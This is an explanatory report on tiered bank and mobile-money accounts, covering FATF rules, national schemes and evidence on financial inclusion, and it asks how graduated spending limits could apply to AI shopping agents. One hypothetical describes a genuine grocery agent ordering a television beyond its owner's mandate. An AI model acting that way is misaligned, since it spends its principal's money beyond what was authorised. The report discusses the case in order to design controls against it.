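# Graduated identity and spending limits for AI agents, modelled on tiered bank accounts

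## What is a tiered account, and what would a tier for an AI agent be?

A tiered account is a bank or mobile-money account whose limits depend on how much the provider knows about the holder. In a hypothetical example, a customer who gives only her name and phone number could hold at most $200. Showing a national identity card would raise the limit to $2,000, and also proving her address would remove it. Regulators in many countries allow these accounts so that people with few identity documents can save, receive wages and pay bills through a bank instead of in cash.

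Banks, shops and card networks now also have to deal with unfamiliar AI agents. An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act, for example by paying, without a person approving each step. A shop that receives an order from an agent often cannot tell whose agent it is or what its owner allowed it to buy. An alternative to refusing the order is to follow the model of the tiered account, letting an unfamiliar agent spend a little at first and raising the limit as evidence about it comes in.

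### Why financial firms identify their customers

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. A drug dealer with $50,000 in banknotes cannot easily buy a flat, because the seller, the lawyer and the tax office may each ask where the money came from. So the dealer pays the cash into several accounts in small amounts, moves it between them and through one or two companies, and then receives it as a consultant's fee. Each transfer makes the origin harder to trace. Because banks see these transfers as they happen and the police mostly do not, governments require banks to find out who their customers are, monitor their transactions and report anything that looks suspicious. These duties also help to keep money from terrorist groups and people under sanctions.

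These checks are called customer due diligence, which bankers also call "know your customer". The firm establishes the customer's identity from a document or database it trusts. It also finds out what the account is for and who controls it, if that is someone other than the customer. It then compares the payments with those answers, which matters as much as checking identity. A student whose account takes in $9,000 from eleven strangers and empties within the hour may have passed every identity check. The account is probably a mule account, which one person opens or lends and another uses to move criminal money.

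A full check also requires documents that many honest people don't have, because nobody registered their birth, they fled a country without a passport, or they live in a settlement where no utility company sends bills. Checking a customer who will keep $30 in the account costs a bank about as much as checking one who will keep $30,000. Because a bank earns little from customers with small balances and could be fined if one of them turns out to be a money launderer, it may refuse them all, a practice known as de-risking.

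Elisa de Anda Madrazo objected to such exclusion while she was president of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standard against money laundering. She held that most of the people whom banks shut out are no riskier than anyone else, and lack only money or documents. She also argued that shutting them out makes crime harder to fight, because it enlarges the cash markets in which criminals hide their dealings. By that argument, letting people in improves security as well as helping those who were excluded.

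### Trading evidence for limits

FATF's remedy is the risk-based approach, which holds that the strength of a control should match the assessed risk. Standard due diligence is the ordinary set of checks. A firm may use simplified due diligence where the assessed risk is lower, and might then accept a less formal document or ask fewer questions about the purpose of the account. Enhanced due diligence is for higher-risk cases, and typically adds questions about where the customer's wealth came from and closer monitoring afterwards.

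Lighter checks can still draw on good evidence. FATF reports that in Sweden the bankers' association and the migration agency set up an online process through which the agency confirms an asylum seeker's identity to a bank. A revision by FATF (2025) also clarified that dealing with a customer who never appears in person is an example of potentially higher risk only where the firm has not taken suitable steps to reduce that risk. This is a useful precedent for software, which cannot appear in person.

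A tiered account applies this principle. A tier is a class of account or credential that pairs a level of evidence about the holder with a set of permissions and limits. A limit is a ceiling on a single payment, on a balance, or on the total moved in a period. Schemes often need more than one of these. An account that may hold only $200 can still move $6,000 a month if the holder fills and empties it every day, so a cap on the balance alone would do little to stop a launderer. A trigger is an event that moves a holder to another tier, requires human approval or suspends the holder. Examples include showing an identity card and receiving a sudden run of payments from strangers.

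The $200 ceiling makes the low-tier account low-risk. The bank hasn't concluded that the woman with only a phone number is honest, and it knows less about her than about any other customer. Evidence about a customer reduces the chance that an account serves a criminal, and a limit reduces what a criminal can do with it, so a bank can accept less evidence if it sets a lower limit. Suppose that one in 50 lightly checked accounts ends up in criminal hands, compared with one in 500 fully checked accounts. If the ceilings are $200 and $2,000 respectively, the average exposure is $4 per account in both tiers.

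Those odds are made up, and the calculation assumes that each account belongs to a different person. Someone who opens 500 light accounts under 500 names has a combined limit of $100,000, though no single account looks alarming. Computer scientists call gaining an advantage by posing as many separate participants a Sybil attack. A limit per account is only as effective as the provider's ability to stop one person from holding hundreds of accounts. That is harder with AI agents, because copying software is easier than impersonating people.

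### Agents, principals and mandates

The agents considered here do fairly ordinary chores. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of a system that tracks the level in a household's gas tank, finds the most cost-effective supplier of propane and arranges a refill. Another example is an assistant that a household tells to keep the kitchen stocked for under $150 a week.

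The household is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Its recorded instruction is a mandate, a principal's grant of authority to an agent that states what the agent may do, up to what amount and until when. A workable mandate would be more exact than the household's spoken instruction. It might let the assistant buy food and cleaning goods from three named shops, spending no more than $150 in any seven days, until the end of June. The assistant may also carry a credential, a digitally signed statement about an agent that another party can check. The household's bank could issue one stating that this software acts for a customer the bank has verified. The bank signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that it came from the bank and that nobody has altered it since.

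When the milk runs low, the assistant compares prices and sends a $62 order with its credential and mandate. The payment provider checks the signatures, confirms that the shop is on the list, and adds the $62 to the $71 spent in the past seven days. The total of $133 is within the limit, so the provider approves the payment. It would refuse a $30 order the next day because that would bring the total to $163, which is over the limit.

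That check is plain arithmetic, and Davidovic and Tourpe argue that it should stay that way. A language model samples its output from probabilities, so the same instruction can produce different baskets on different days. They would let the model plan a purchase but have fixed rules authorise and settle the payment. They also point to a legal difficulty. Most payment regimes require that a firm can trace each payment order to an authorised instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent, but this household approved only a rule that allowed the milk, not the purchase itself. An AI agent's service also depends on someone other than the account holder operating the account, which is what makes a mule account abusive.

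Agents already buy things for people. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse, an agent made by Meta, in the six weeks after its release on 8 September 2026, as Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Meta had to arrange with Stripe, its payment processor, to raise credit limits in the first week. In a tiered account, a holder moves up when the provider learns more about them. Zuckerberg attributed the higher limits to the volume of purchases and did not mention anything that either company had learned about the agents.

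AI agents still spend little compared with ordinary commerce. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, equal to 0.05% of its $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) covers orders across one company's network of merchants. Orders that agents completed themselves, from finding the product to paying, averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases. If Stripe's agent orders were of similar size, there were only about 92,000. China may be further along. Alipay's AI payment service handled more than 120 million transactions in one February week, according to the company release behind PYMNTS's *Alipay’s AI Payment and Health Apps Top 100 Million Users* (2026), though that figure may well include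 many payments that a customer approved on the spot.

### What a tier for an agent would grade

With a tiered account, a bank accepts less evidence about the holder and in return limits the harm the holder can do. The same arrangement might work for AI agents. A bank, card network or shop could accept an agent it knows little about, on condition that the agent can spend only a little, and raise the limit as the evidence improves. Firms could instead refuse every agent they do not recognise, which is de-risking again, or treat every agent as if it were its owner, with the owner's full spending power. A graduated scheme is attractive only if it does better than both of these alternatives.

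We first have to define "evidence about the agent", which could mean evidence of identity, authority or behaviour. People in payments have so far concentrated on identity and authority. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk written for Nordic merchants, splits the question of who placed an order into three: which agent placed it, whom the agent acts for, and whether that person told it to place the order. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports an almost identical list from Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies. "Know your agent" is the trade's name for checking these things before dealing with an agent. Both lists leave out whether the agent can be trusted to do the job properly.

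The grocery assistant shows how the three differ. If a thief's software impersonates the household's assistant, that is a failure of identity, which a sound credential would have prevented. If the genuine assistant orders a television, it has exceeded its authority, and a check against the mandate would catch that. But the genuine assistant could also stay within its mandate and spend $140 on onions, or pay a fraudster who has broken into the website of one of the three approved shops. Every signature would be valid and the total would be under $150, so only evidence of how the software behaves, from tests or a record of past purchases, would have given any warning.

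Banking has versions of all three. The woman with only a phone number has a low limit because the bank cannot be sure who she is. The bank may know an employee with a company card well, and the card's $500 cap reflects what the employer chose to delegate. In Singapore, FATF notes, the central bank works with retail banks to offer limited-purpose accounts to people with higher risks, such as former offenders in serious financial crimes. The bank knows exactly who the customer is, but it restricts the account and monitors it closely because of what the customer has done.

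Tiered accounts for people without identity documents mostly set their tiers by how well the bank has verified the customer's identity. This is reasonable for people, because the police can find a customer whom the bank can name, and that gives the customer some reason to be honest. Identifying a software agent doesn't deter it in this way. As Birch observes, agents have no money, rights or liabilities of their own, so identifying one is useful mainly because it leads to a principal who does. He adds that if the chain of authority begins with a shell company, the agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". Even a flawless chain that begins with a solvent, law-abiding household is no evidence that the agent can shop competently.

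A single ladder of tiers could therefore mislead. A large retailer's purchasing agent might have an excellent credential and authority to spend $50,000, but run on a model released yesterday. A hobbyist's shopping program might have run for two years without a fault while its owner stayed anonymous. A shop would learn very little from seeing both labelled "tier two". A cautious scheme would set a separate ceiling for each kind of evidence and apply the lowest. If a card network allowed $500 a week to agents with the grocery assistant's level of identification, the household had authorised $150, and the software's short record justified $100, the assistant could spend $100.

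That rule is probably too strict in some cases, since a well-identified principal who will cover any loss might reasonably make up for a short record. But it does show who would have to supply each number. The principal sets the ceiling on authority, and a bank or network can set the one on identity with methods it already partly has. There is no obvious party to set the one on behaviour, and Gordon quotes Benson Wong of JPMorgan Private Bank on why that gap matters: an agent that answers a question wrongly causes embarrassment, but one that carries out a whole task wrongly can do damage on a far larger scale.

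## How do tiered account rules work?

Regulators were writing tiered rules for bank and mobile-money customers by 2011, and they have since set figures for most parts of the design. They work within FATF's Recommendations, which countries write into their own law. Assessors then rate each country against the Recommendations.

### What the international standard requires

On 25 February 2025, FATF amended Recommendation 1, which contains the risk-based approach. Countries could already let firms use simplified due diligence where the risk was lower, but now they must "allow and encourage" it. FATF also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout, partly to match the language of people who work on financial inclusion. It defined a proportionate measure as one that corresponds to the identified risk and effectively reduces it. The change in wording probably matters less than the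 new duty on countries.

That duty falls on governments. Banks need only consider varying their checks with the type and level of risk. A bank could consider this, decide that a customer with $30 isn't worth the trouble, and turn her away without breaking the rule. The amendment does more to address another reason banks refuse customers, fear of their supervisors. Supervisors must now take into account what a firm has already done to reduce a risk, so that firms don't add excessive checks to satisfy an official with incomplete information. This may reassure compliance departments, but it doesn't make small accounts profitable.

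In June 2025 FATF followed the amendment with guidance on applying it, including case studies. In one, the Dutch banks' association sorted dealings connected with countries on the European Union's high-risk list into low-, neutral- and high-risk scenarios, and specified how a bank should approach each. This lets Dutch banks distinguish between customers they might otherwise have treated as uniformly high-risk. Such examples seem to be scarce. *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance*, in which the financial inclusion research group CGAP responded to the draft, asked for more cases of firms identifying lower risk and designing lighter checks. It added that if there are none, FATF should treat that as a finding too.

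The guidance also warns that being excluded from banking does not automatically make a person low-risk. FATF's president at the time had argued only that most excluded people are no riskier than anyone else, and customers of ordinary risk get ordinary checks. A regulator that wants to allow lighter checks for people banks know almost nothing about therefore needs another reason to consider the risk lower.

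Limits on an account can justify simpler checks on its holder. The World Bank's *Designing appropriate SDD measures*, a manual on simplified due diligence, separates inherent risk, which exists before a firm applies any controls, from the residual risk that remains afterwards. In a quiet rural district, the inherent risk may already be low enough for simple checks. Elsewhere, a regulator can reduce the residual risk by restricting the product. FATF's examples of lower risk include products that, to widen access, offer "appropriately defined and limited services to certain types of customers". Tiered accounts rely on this provision, but the bank must drop the lighter checks as soon as it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing.

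FATF leaves the limits on tiers to national authorities and sets few amounts itself. Its threshold for customer due diligence on a one-off transaction is 15,000 dollars or euros, and its minimum threshold for cross-border wire transfers is 1,000. Most countries that simplify their checks write the terms into regulation, according to *Overcoming the Know Your Customer hurdle* (Kipkemboi, Woodsome and Pisa, 2019), a report for the mobile operators' trade body. South Africa instead lets each financial institution decide its own policy. FATF permits both approaches. At least 60 countries have some simplification or exemption, according to the report, which uses a World Bank survey from 2017.

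### The parts of a tier

Ghana's 2015 mobile-money rules required more evidence from customers for each higher tier of account. A customer could open the lowest account with any photo identification that reliably showed who she was, and she had to state her address but not prove it. For the middle account, she needed a document from an official list, such as a passport or a voter card. The highest account also required a document such as a tenancy agreement, a utility bill or an employer's reference, which the provider had to validate. Providers could reuse the documents a customer had shown when she registered her SIM card if they checked them against the telecoms regulator's database within 48 hours.

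Some countries require less identification. Liberia's 2014 rules let providers accept a customer without formal identification if a properly identified clergyman or village head vouches for them. Jordan let refugees use identity numbers issued by the United Nations. Mexico's lowest level is an anonymous prepaid card that requires no identification.

A provider can also lighten one check while strengthening another. If a bank asks for less proof of identity but monitors payments more closely, FATF still calls this simplified due diligence. The World Bank's manual recommends considering this approach when excluded people struggle to prove who they are. The closer monitoring adds no paperwork for the customer, but the bank has to pay for it.

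Each kind of account limit constrains a different kind of customer. A cap on single payments stops a family from buying a refrigerator, even if the family spends almost nothing for the rest of the year. A monthly cap allows the refrigerator but may block a trader who makes many small purchases. A cap on the balance mainly restricts people who save. Mexico's regulators limited deposits, rather than withdrawals or balances, so that the same rules could serve both savings and everyday payment accounts.

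Some customers need a high limit only occasionally. Farmers may receive much of their year's income when they sell the harvest, and regulators come under pressure to raise everyone's cap to suit them. The World Bank suggests letting customers exceed the cap a fixed number of times a year, or creating a separate product for farmers and small traders. From 19 May to 15 June 2025, while people were buying animals for sacrifice, the State Bank of Pakistan (2025) removed the daily limit on several kinds of account, including level 1, the tier above the country's lowest. Because the end date was fixed, nobody had to decide afterwards whether each customer should keep the higher limit.

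Regulators can also bar particular functions. Their choices may depend on the main risks in a country and on what people there most need an account for. Mexico's anonymous card pays for goods and services inside the country but cannot transfer money to another person. The authorities feared that people would send the cards abroad to avoid customs checks for cash. Nigeria barred international transfers from its lower two levels, while the Philippines, where many families depend on money from relatives overseas, extended its tiers to cover such transfers.

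A scheme for refugees in Kenya restricted the account still further. The World Food Programme and Safaricom, a mobile operator, sent electronic food vouchers to phones with special SIM cards. Refugees could redeem the vouchers with approved vendors in the camps, but could not use the cards for calls, texts or outside mobile-money services. A stolen voucher could therefore buy little except food from an approved vendor. The list of three approved shops in the grocery assistant's mandate protects the household in much the same way, without anyone having to judge whether a purchase looks suspicious.

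Under Ghana's limits, a customer could get around a tier by opening a few extra accounts. She could move 3,000 cedis a month through the lowest account and 20,000 through the middle one. With seven of the lowest accounts, each from a different provider, she could move 21,000 cedis a month, more than the middle tier allowed, without producing a document from the official list. A rule of one account per customer would not stop her if each provider could see only its own records.

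The World Bank proposes several partial remedies. Supervisors could look across providers for people with more than one limited account. A 2018 European Union directive already requires member states to set up central systems for identifying bank account holders. Providers could also ask each new customer to declare that she has no similar account elsewhere. A criminal would lie, but if monitoring later uncovered the second account, the false declaration would make an innocent explanation less likely. The seven Ghanaian accounts would at least lead back to one person with one face, whereas anyone setting up a central register of AI agents would first have to decide what counts as one agent.

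Monitoring also helps when one person lends an account to another. Someone who abuses a low-limit account will often use it differently from a customer who receives wages and buys food, so banks can compare each account with the normal pattern for its tier. This works better if most customers in the tier use their accounts in similar ways. If a tier is designed for both pensioners and cattle traders, its normal pattern is less distinct, and a criminal can hide more easily.

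Finally, a scheme needs a condition for moving up a tier. In Ghana the customer had to produce better documents. The World Bank reproduces a hypothetical case from FATF's 2020 guidance on digital identity in which the account's history serves as the evidence instead. The customer has a digital identity that she obtained without proving who she is, so her first account has very low limits and no cross-border payments. Her wages are paid into it, which helps the bank verify her job and the source of her money. She pays regularly for a phone and utilities, and the bank uses her transaction data to confirm her address. When the bank is confident enough about her identity and the risk she poses, it offers her a standard account and later a small loan.

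This model needs a law that lets the bank decide what counts as adequate proof. The example assumes rules that require the bank to have a reasonable basis for believing it knows its customers, but do not prescribe how it establishes this. Under a fixed list like Ghana's, the same woman could pay her bills for ten years and remain on the lowest level because she has no voter card. However, a fixed list is easier to audit, and it prevents a bank from moving customers to a higher level because it wants their business.

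### National schemes compared

Most of the figures below come from Kipkemboi and colleagues, who converted them to dollars at the rates of the time. Pakistan's original figures are in the State Bank of Pakistan's *BPRD Circular No. 09 of 2011* (2011), and MicroCapital, a news service on small-scale finance, reported the 2016 revision. Nigeria's figures combine its 2013 tier rules with a 2017 circular that reviewed mobile wallet limits, so they don't all come from the original design.

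| Tier and date | Evidence from the customer | Limits on money moved | Highest balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, level 1 (described in 2019) | None | Monthly cap on deposits | No cap listed |
| Brazil, simplified e-money account (described in 2019) | Full name and taxpayer number | None listed | 5,000 reais ($1,300) |
| Pakistan, level 0 (2011) | Photo and verification documents | 15,000 rupees a day, 25,000 a month, 120,000 a year | 100,000 rupees |
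| Pakistan, level 0 (2016) | Not listed | 25,000 rupees a day, 40,000 a month, 200,000 a year ($1,910) | 200,000 rupees ($1,910) |
| Liberia, level 1 (2014) | Alternative documents or a referee | $250 a day, $2,000 a month | $1,000 |
| Ghana, level 1 (2015) | Any reliable photo identification | 300 cedis a day, 3,000 a month ($612) | 1,000 cedis ($204) |
| Ghana, level 2 (2015) | Document from an official list | 2,000 cedis a day, 20,000 a month ($4,077) | 10,000 cedis ($2,039) |
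| Ghana, level 3 (2015) | The same, plus a document such as a utility bill | 5,000 cedis a day, 50,000 a month ($10,193) | 20,000 cedis ($4,077) |
| Nigeria, level 1 (2013 and 2017) | Passport photograph and unverified personal details | 50,000 naira a day ($137) | 300,000 naira ($822) |
| Nigeria, level 2 (2013 and 2017) | Verified identity and bank verification number | 200,000 naira a day ($548) | 500,000 naira ($1,370) |
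| Nigeria, level 3 (2013 and 2017) | Full customer due diligence | 5,000,000 naira a day ($13,700) | No cap |

These amounts show how regulators designed their tiers at the dates given, but they are a poor guide to what a customer can do today, because inflation and devaluation change what a fixed limit is worth. Regulators also revise the rules. The State Bank of Pakistan's *Consolidated Customer Onboarding Framework* (2025) replaced the onboarding provisions of the 2019 branchless banking regulations. Dawn (2025) reported that providers must now complete a biometric check before opening an account or wallet, which appears to end the easier entry that level 0 offered.

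The lowest tiers in the table differed much more in how much money could pass through them in a year than in how much they could hold. Nigeria's level 1 could hold $822 and Liberia's $1,000, while Pakistan's level 0 could hold $1,910 after the 2016 revision. Nigeria listed only a daily limit on its level 1, and a customer who reached it every day would move about $50,000 in a year. The yearly maximum was $24,000 for Liberia, about $7,300 for Ghana and $1,910 for Pakistan. So the Nigerian account, which a customer could open with a photograph and some unverified statements, could hold less than half as much as the Pakistani one but move about 26 times as much in a year.

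That capacity would also matter more than the balance for a shopping agent, since an agent that spends from its owner's account may never hold a balance of its own. If a scheme for agents copied only the balance limits, it would restrict them very little.

### How Pakistan's limits interact

Pakistan's 2019 regulations set daily, monthly and yearly limits on the same account. A level 0 customer could move up to 25,000 rupees a day, 50,000 a month and 200,000 a year. The daily limit alone would have allowed just over 9.1 million rupees a year. The monthly limit reduced that to 600,000, and the yearly limit to 200,000.

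Suppose a customer spends as much as the rules allow, starting on 1 January, and the limits reset with the calendar. She spends 25,000 rupees that day and 25,000 on 2 January, which uses up the monthly limit. She does the same at the start of February, March and April. By the end of 2 April she has spent 200,000 rupees over eight days. That is the yearly limit, equal to four monthly limits, so she cannot make another payment from the account until the new year.

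Customers with more ordinary habits reach different limits. Someone who usually spends 10,000 rupees a month but needs a 40,000-rupee refrigerator would exceed the daily limit, and has to find a shop that will take payment over two days. A shopkeeper who restocks for 60,000 rupees would exceed the monthly limit. A worker who spends her wage of 30,000 rupees every month stays within both, but reaches the yearly limit of 200,000 rupees during the seventh month. The yearly limit affects anyone who averages more than 16,667 rupees a month over the year, which is a third of the monthly limit.

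The worker may well not expect to use up her yearly allowance in four months, because a provider can truthfully tell her that she may spend 50,000 rupees a month. The yearly allowance covered 4.8 months of spending at the monthly limit under the 2011 rules and five months under the 2016 rules. When the monthly limit later rose from 40,000 to 50,000 rupees, the yearly limit stayed at 200,000, so a customer could spend her allowance faster but could not spend more over the year.

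An annual limit may suit someone with an uneven income, such as a farmer who earns most of his money in two months of the year. It also gives the bank a firm ceiling on what any one account can move in a year. It suits a monthly wage badly, because the allowance may run out before December, when the employer will still want to pay into the account. A wage earner could move up a tier before the allowance ran out, but only if she had the required documents.

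The balance limit adds almost no further restriction, because the 2016 rules set it at 200,000 rupees, the same as the yearly limit. If the flow limits counted incoming money, a customer who started with an empty account could not exceed the balance limit in her first year, even if she saved everything she received. It would restrict her only if she carried savings into a second year.

The State Bank of Pakistan kept a separate control on cash. During the pandemic, it let level 0 customers deposit or withdraw up to 25,000 rupees a month without a biometric check, and its *Measures to Combat COVID 19 Pandemic* (2020) extended this exception to the end of that year. A customer could therefore be well within her spending limits and still need to prove her identity before withdrawing cash, which is harder to trace than a payment to another account.

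### Limits for customers with a known record

Singapore's limited-purpose accounts are for former offenders and others whom banks consider a higher risk. Holders can make payments and receive a salary and government payouts, but money can come only from sources agreed with the bank.

Restricting who can pay into the account addresses the danger better than a low balance limit would. A mule account is useful to criminals because strangers can pay into it. A $200 cap would interfere with the holder's wages at least as much as with any crime, whereas a list of approved payers lets the whole salary through and keeps strangers out. The bank can draw up this list only because it knows what the holder did before.

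In *Bank Accounts for Ex-offenders*, Manap (2025) asked Singapore's government in Parliament how many people had taken up the accounts. Chee Hong Tat, the Second Minister for Finance, replied that banks had offered more than 3,600 between January 2022 and June 2024, or about 120 a month. He did not say how many holders had misused them. The figure is good evidence that banks will accept customers who pose a known risk if they can restrict the account, but it does not show how well the restrictions work.

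Banks still decide each case, and some people get no account. Chee said banks may refuse people whose risk the safeguards cannot contain, such as those who repeatedly let others misuse their accounts, have violated financial sanctions or will not cooperate with the bank's checks. FATF's description of the scheme adds that banks must document their risk assessments and provide a clear process for reviewing rejections and closures. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written reply to PQ on the number of individuals* also describes a route for appeals, in which the prison service and Yellow Ribbon Singapore, which helps former offenders, refer people who cannot open an account to the central bank.

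The central bank cannot compel a bank to accept a customer. When Manap appealed unsuccessfully to six banks on behalf of a woman who needed an account to receive her salary, the central bank offered to forward her case to three of them. Chee said the woman had served a sentence for money laundering after she kept receiving funds from strangers despite repeated police warnings. Chee added that one of her accounts was still under a seizure order and that she had not given the banks the information and documents they needed. A limited-purpose account depends on an agreed list of payers, and the banks had little reason to trust her to keep to one.

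## Did tiered accounts bring people into formal finance?

Tiered accounts have probably brought some people into formal finance who could not have opened an ordinary account, but there is no good estimate of how many. Most of the evidence is account totals, national surveys taken a few years apart, and comparisons between countries. Few studies appear to isolate the effect of the tiers.

A person may also open an account and never use it, or use it for years without moving up a tier. According to CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized*, FATF used to define financial inclusion by access alone but now also counts active use. CGAP cites restrictive tiers as an example of a measure that could improve only access.

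### Which documents keep people out

Tiered accounts can help only where paperwork is part of the problem. In the World Bank's 2017 Global Findex survey, about 20% of adults without an account cited a lack of documents as a reason, according to *Identifying and Verifying Customers* (Gelb and Castrillon, 2019). Lack of money was a far more common reason. In sub-Saharan Africa, 76% cited it, while 27% cited documents. Gelb and Castrillon think the figure for documents understates the problem because paperwork also raises banks' costs, so some people who cited high fees may have been affected by it indirectly.

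Their study for the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, covers 51 low- and middle-income countries. They compared the number of documents that commercial banks required for an ordinary account with the share of the poorest 40% of people who had one. The correlation was -0.30, so where banks required more documents, a smaller share of poor people tended to have accounts. The relationship is weak, because squaring the correlation shows that the number of documents accounts for only about 9% of the variation between countries. Some of that 9% may reflect poverty, since poorer countries may have both more required documents and fewer banks. The count also treats every document as equally hard to get, and the study leaves out mobile money because comparable data did not exist.

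The type of document required seems to matter more than the number of documents. In most of the countries that required an identity card, far more people had a card than had an account, so the card requirement cannot be what kept most of them out. Proof of address is much harder to produce. Gelb and Castrillon cite survey data from Tanzania, where 74% of respondents had identification but only 11% had both identification and proof of address. In Uganda the figures were 69% and 12%.

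The study's closest test of tiers compares countries by how they treat proof of address. Countries that required it and allowed no simplified checks had lower account ownership, on average, than countries that did not require it or that allowed simplified checks. The same was true among the poorest 40%. This supports simplification, but account ownership varied widely within each group, and governments that simplify their rules may also be widening access in other ways.

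It is unclear whether requiring proof of income or employment keeps street traders and day labourers from opening bank accounts. Among countries where banks required this proof, account ownership fell steeply as informal work became more common, with a correlation of -0.7. But ownership also fell with informal work in countries without the requirement, and informal workers may have less money to put in a bank. Gelb and Castrillon tested whether the effect was stronger where the requirement existed and found no statistically significant difference, possibly because they had too few countries.

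In Peru, about 98% of people had an identity card and banks required nothing more to open an account, but 43% of adults had one in 2017. Among those without an account, 59% cited the cost and 29% cited missing documents. The Philippines had no widely held national card, and banks there could ask for up to six further kinds of evidence. In that country, 34% of adults had an account, and 45% of the rest cited missing documents. A low tier would probably have helped many more people in the Philippines than in Peru, where lower fees look like the better remedy.

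### Account totals in Senegal, Mexico and Nigeria

In Senegal, 42% of people aged 15 and over had an account in 2017, according to a summary of the country's payments market by the United Nations Capital Development Fund (UNCDF, 2018). By 2021 the share had risen 14 percentage points to 56%. That is a large increase for four years, and Senegal does let people without government identification open limited mobile wallets.

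But the market changed in other ways during those years. Wave, a payments company independent of the phone operators, entered in 2018 with a 1% fee for transfers between people and an app that customers found easy to use. *Disruption vs sustainability* (2024), by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, describes how Wave disrupted a market that the operators' own services had dominated. Conditions for growth were already good. UNCDF recorded mobile penetration of 103% and 190 active agents (local outlets where customers pay in and withdraw cash) per 100,000 adults. Cheaper transfers could have drawn in new users even under the old identity rules.

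Mexico introduced its four account levels in 2011. The Atlanta Fed's *Overcoming KYC Banking Barriers* (2024) judges them a success for families receiving income support. Those families had an unusually strong reason to open an account, because the government had money to send them, so their response is a poor guide to what people without such payments would do.

CGAP's *Mexico's Tiered KYC* explains that the Mexican authorities wanted to bring prepaid cards under closer oversight as well as make accounts easier to open. If an issuer moved its existing cards into the new scheme, the number of simplified accounts would rise without any new customers. CGAP also found that the more successful kinds of simplified account tended to accept identification that people could easily get, allow remote opening, and let providers charge for transactions. The last feature suggests that take-up depended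 on whether providers could earn money from the accounts, as well as on customers' identification.

The evidence from Nigeria is thinner. One bank's programme reached over 620,000 accounts, a considerable number for one bank but equivalent to less than 1% of the country's more than 100 million adults. The total doesn't show how many of these customers already had an account elsewhere.

Totals of this kind count accounts, and many people have more than one. The *Senegal DFS Risks Survey Report* found that 75% of users of digital financial services regularly used two or more accounts each month. The totals can also miss people, because 39% of users shared their phones with others, so one wallet may serve a whole family. A household survey such as Findex is therefore much better than a provider's records for measuring how many people have come into formal finance, though it cannot easily separate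 the customers who needed a lower tier from those who did not.

### Why it is hard to isolate the effect of tiers

A regulator usually changes the rules for a whole country on one date. This leaves no similar group of people under the old rules to compare against, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new rules from that of anything else that happened at about the same time.

India eased the rules for small accounts and also let banks accept Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, as sufficient proof of identity. Gelb and Castrillon cite an official's estimate that electronic checks cut the cost of verifying a customer from roughly $15 to $0.50. Indians opened some 340 million accounts, and 80% of adults had one by 2017. Because both changes made it easier to meet identity requirements, we can't tell how much of this growth came from each. A good identity scheme may also make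 the lowest tier less necessary, because people who once lacked papers can pass the ordinary check.

Economists often deal with this problem using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a reform with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose that before a reform 20% of people without identification and 60% of people with it have accounts, and that two years later the figures are 40% and 70%. People with identification did not need the new tier, so their 10-point rise probably reflects phones, banking agents and lower fees. People without identification gained 20 points, so the estimated effect of the tier is the extra 10 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 20 to the tier.

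The estimate is sound only if both groups would have gained equally without the reform. That assumption would fail if the new bank agents mostly opened in villages where few people had identity papers. A national identity scheme is also a problem because people who receive a card during the study switch groups. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time or classify them by the papers they held at the start.

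If providers introduced the lower tier in different districts at different times, the districts still waiting might make a better comparison group. But providers that chose their own timetable would probably start where they expected the most customers, and those districts might have grown faster anyway. Setting the order by lottery would avoid this problem.

Gelb (2016), in *Balancing Financial Integrity with Financial Inclusion*, wrote that research on the trade-off between identity rules and inclusion was urgently needed. Three years later, he and Castrillon described their cross-country results as only suggestive. Those results support the view that heavy paperwork can exclude people, but they cannot be used to estimate how many people a given tier would bring into formal finance.

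### Using the account and moving up

One Senegalese provider's figures for September 2024 are among the few that show what happens after people open accounts. Of its wallets, 44.8% were at the lower level and 55.1% at the higher. Among its monthly active customers, 32% were at the lower level and 68% at the higher.

Lower-level customers were less likely to be active than higher-level ones under either reading of the activity figures, 32% for the lower level and 68% for the higher. The figures seem more likely to be shares of all active customers, because they add up to exactly 100%. In that case, a lower-level customer was about 58% as likely to be active as a higher-level one, assuming that each customer had one wallet. If the figures are instead the percentage of customers at each level who were active, a lower-level customer was a little under half as likely to be active.

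The lower limits could well have discouraged people from using their wallets, but the customers on each level may also have differed. Someone who expects to make many payments has more reason to produce a document and get the higher level. People on the lower level may have less money, or may have opened the wallet to receive a single transfer. Separating the effect of the limits from these differences would require another comparison group.

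Of the active customers on the lower level, 52% had no government identification. This is probably the best evidence that tiers reach the people they are meant for, because these customers were using the service and would have failed an ordinary identity check. They made up 14% to 17% of all the provider's active customers, depending on how the activity figures are read. Some may have had another account, perhaps at a provider that also accepted them without identification, so the share who were new to formal finance could be smaller.

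The other 48% had government identification but were still on the lower tier, so a lack of documents was not what kept them there. They may not have needed higher limits, or may have found the upgrade too much trouble.

None of these figures measures movement between tiers. The 55.1% of wallets at the higher level includes any that started there, so the figure could be the same even if nobody had moved up. To measure movement, a provider would have to take everyone who opened a lower-level wallet in a particular month and count how many had reached the higher level a year later, how many were still active on the lower one, and how many had stopped using their wallets. These counts would be particularly useful to people designing tiers for AI agents, because the case for starting an agent on a low limit depends partly on whether good agents can move to a higher one.

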